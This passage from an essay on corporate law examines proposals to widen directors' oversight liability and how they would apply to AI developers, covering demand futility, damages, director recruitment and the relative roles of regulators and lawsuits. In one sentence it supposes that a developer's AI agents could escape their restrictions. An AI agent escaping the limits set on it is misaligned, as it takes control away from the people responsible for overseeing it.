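Arlen presents much of this as existing law, but that is hard to reconcile with the Boeing ruling. The directors in that case left the stamping problem to managers and apparently never learned what the FAA's letters were about. A firm rule would have required them to ask. At an AI developer, directors under such a rule would hear about each serious breach of the safety framework and could not plead ignorance later. The threshold for reporting would have to be fairly high, or the important reports would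 get lost among the trivial ones.

Bubb and Cohen propose the most ambitious change. They would replace the present oversight duty with two. The first would require boards to monitor compliance with any law that forbids conduct, whether or not it is central to the business. Directors would be liable for grossly negligent monitoring, and no charter could excuse them, because the duty would also protect the public and shareholders can't waive that protection. Directors who never asked what a regulator's letters were about might then be liable. A company could achieve part of this on its own by deleting its exculpation clause, but its board would have to propose giving up its own protection.

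This duty would also make it easier to show that demand is futile. In the earlier example of the battery maker, all twelve directors, not just six, would have a conflict if they had been neglecting a legal requirement. But legislators would have to add an exception for the new duty to the exculpation statute, or a court would have to fit it into an existing one. The courts seem unlikely to do so soon. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that Zurn now sits on the state's Supreme Court.

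The second duty would cover business risks, including dangers that no law addresses. Charters could still excuse directors for gross negligence in monitoring those risks, but not for consciously ignoring a danger they knew they had a duty to monitor, since that is bad faith. The second duty might matter more for AI than the first, because so many of the hazards are still legal. A board that deliberately avoided asking whether its AI agents could escape their restrictions could be liable even if no statute required the company to restrain them.

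Federal banking law already allows similar claims. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed banks, can sue their directors and officers for gross negligence. As in a bankruptcy, the old board has no say in whether it does. In October 2025 a federal court let the FDIC pursue such claims over the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, where the neglected danger was an ordinary business risk. Bubb and Cohen cite the case to show that courts can review this kind of conduct. They don't propose an equivalent for AI, where no agency takes over a failed developer.

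They and Shapira would also change how courts calculate damages. Courts have traditionally subtracted what a company gained by breaking the law from what it lost. Birch, the imaginary developer in the previous section, gained $80 million by launching on time and later lost $401 million, so under this rule its directors would owe at most $321 million. Under the proposed rule, they could owe the full $401 million. The change would do little about violations that the authorities never catch.

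The new rule would also let shareholders keep the profits of a crime and recover its costs. Shapira cites the legal scholar Cynthia Williams's suggestion to put the money into funds for the people the company injured. Of these changes, only this one would pay the victims of an AI accident.

Delaware's legislature could also restore the broad inspection rights that Shapira defended before the 2025 amendment narrowed them. Shapira admits that disputes over records are expensive, and that shareholders might threaten a long dispute to pressure a company into settling a worthless claim.

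### Objections

Directors who fear liability may spend too much of the company's money on protecting themselves. Bubb and Cohen reply that a gross negligence standard leaves room for ordinary mistakes, that a board with a defensible system would gain little protection by spending more, and that insurance reduces directors' fear. But insurance reduces deterrence by the same amount. A better reply for AI is that a developer that doesn't pay for the harm it causes outsiders is likely to take too few precautions to begin with, so some additional caution would be an improvement. This justifies more safety testing, but not more documentation that protects directors without reducing risk.

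Capable people might also refuse to serve as directors, and there is some evidence for this. Masulis, Shen and Zou (2024), in *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, examined a 1999 federal appeals ruling that made it much harder for investors to bring securities class actions. The quality of newly recruited independent directors improved afterwards, but only among candidates who had not previously been exposed to such suits. The risk of being sued had evidently kept some good people away. AI developers may be especially short of candidates because they need directors who understand an unusual technology. The best reply is that Bubb and Cohen's proposal keeps insurance, and few people will turn down a seat over a loss that an insurer would cover.

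Bubb and Cohen take the danger of companies leaving Delaware more seriously. The brokerage eXp named its pending derivative litigation as a factor when it considered moving to Texas, where oversight claims are much harder to bring. But Delaware also risks losing its role if it is too lenient. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress overrode parts of state corporate law with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it could do so again if Delaware appeared to let companies profit from crime. That threat may restrain Delaware's legislature, but it won't stop an individual developer from moving, as SpaceX already has. Safety statutes are harder to escape. A developer subject to California's AI law can change who may sue its directors by reincorporating in Texas, but it must still follow its safety framework.

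A judge may be poorly equipped to decide whether releasing an AI model was reckless, and will know by the time of the lawsuit that the model did harm. Shapira considers hindsight the biggest drawback of recent oversight litigation, because lawyers with enough documents can always find something that looks bad. Bubb and Cohen reply that judges need only examine the board's process, such as whether someone was responsible for the risk and whether the directors paid attention to the reports. Shapira also argues that judges can more easily tell whether a company broke a rule than whether it made a good decision. Both replies are strongest when the rule is specific. However, judging boards by their process also encourages paperwork.

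### What it would add to regulation and victims' lawsuits

A regulator with the FAA's powers can stop dangerous work without first proving what any director knew. Within hours of the door plug accident, the FAA grounded 171 jets. Less than three weeks later, it effectively capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and refused to lift the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's plan to correct the problems. The shareholders' lawsuit ended in August 2026 without changing anything at the company.

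Lawsuits by injured people are also better suited to protecting the public in one respect. When courts hold a company responsible for the harm it causes, its costs rise with the number of people it hurts, and the money goes to those people.

Oversight suits can still compensate for some of regulators' weaknesses. Regulators detect only a small share of corporate wrongdoing and seldom charge top executives, because it is hard to prove what those executives knew. They also often settle quickly for a large fine, which leaves much of what happened undisclosed. The Securities and Exchange Commission has reportedly let companies negotiate the wording of its press releases.

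Companies can also influence regulators. From 2000 to 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration sent Walmart dozens of letters about lax practices at its pharmacies, which the company apparently ignored. Once lawsuits began to accumulate, it sought help from senior Justice Department officials. Shapira thinks private lawsuits are much less vulnerable to this kind of pressure, and shareholders' lawyers have a financial reason to find out which directors knew what.

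Arlen argues for putting pressure on directors because they control the compliance system and usually have less to lose than managers do from exposing misconduct. The second reason is weaker at AI companies whose founders sit on the board and own billions of dollars in stock.

Shapira acknowledges that shareholders may not want to stop lawbreaking that makes them money. They are also unlikely to discover it themselves, and usually depend on whistleblowers, journalists or investors betting against the company. But few people outside an AI developer can see what its agents do.
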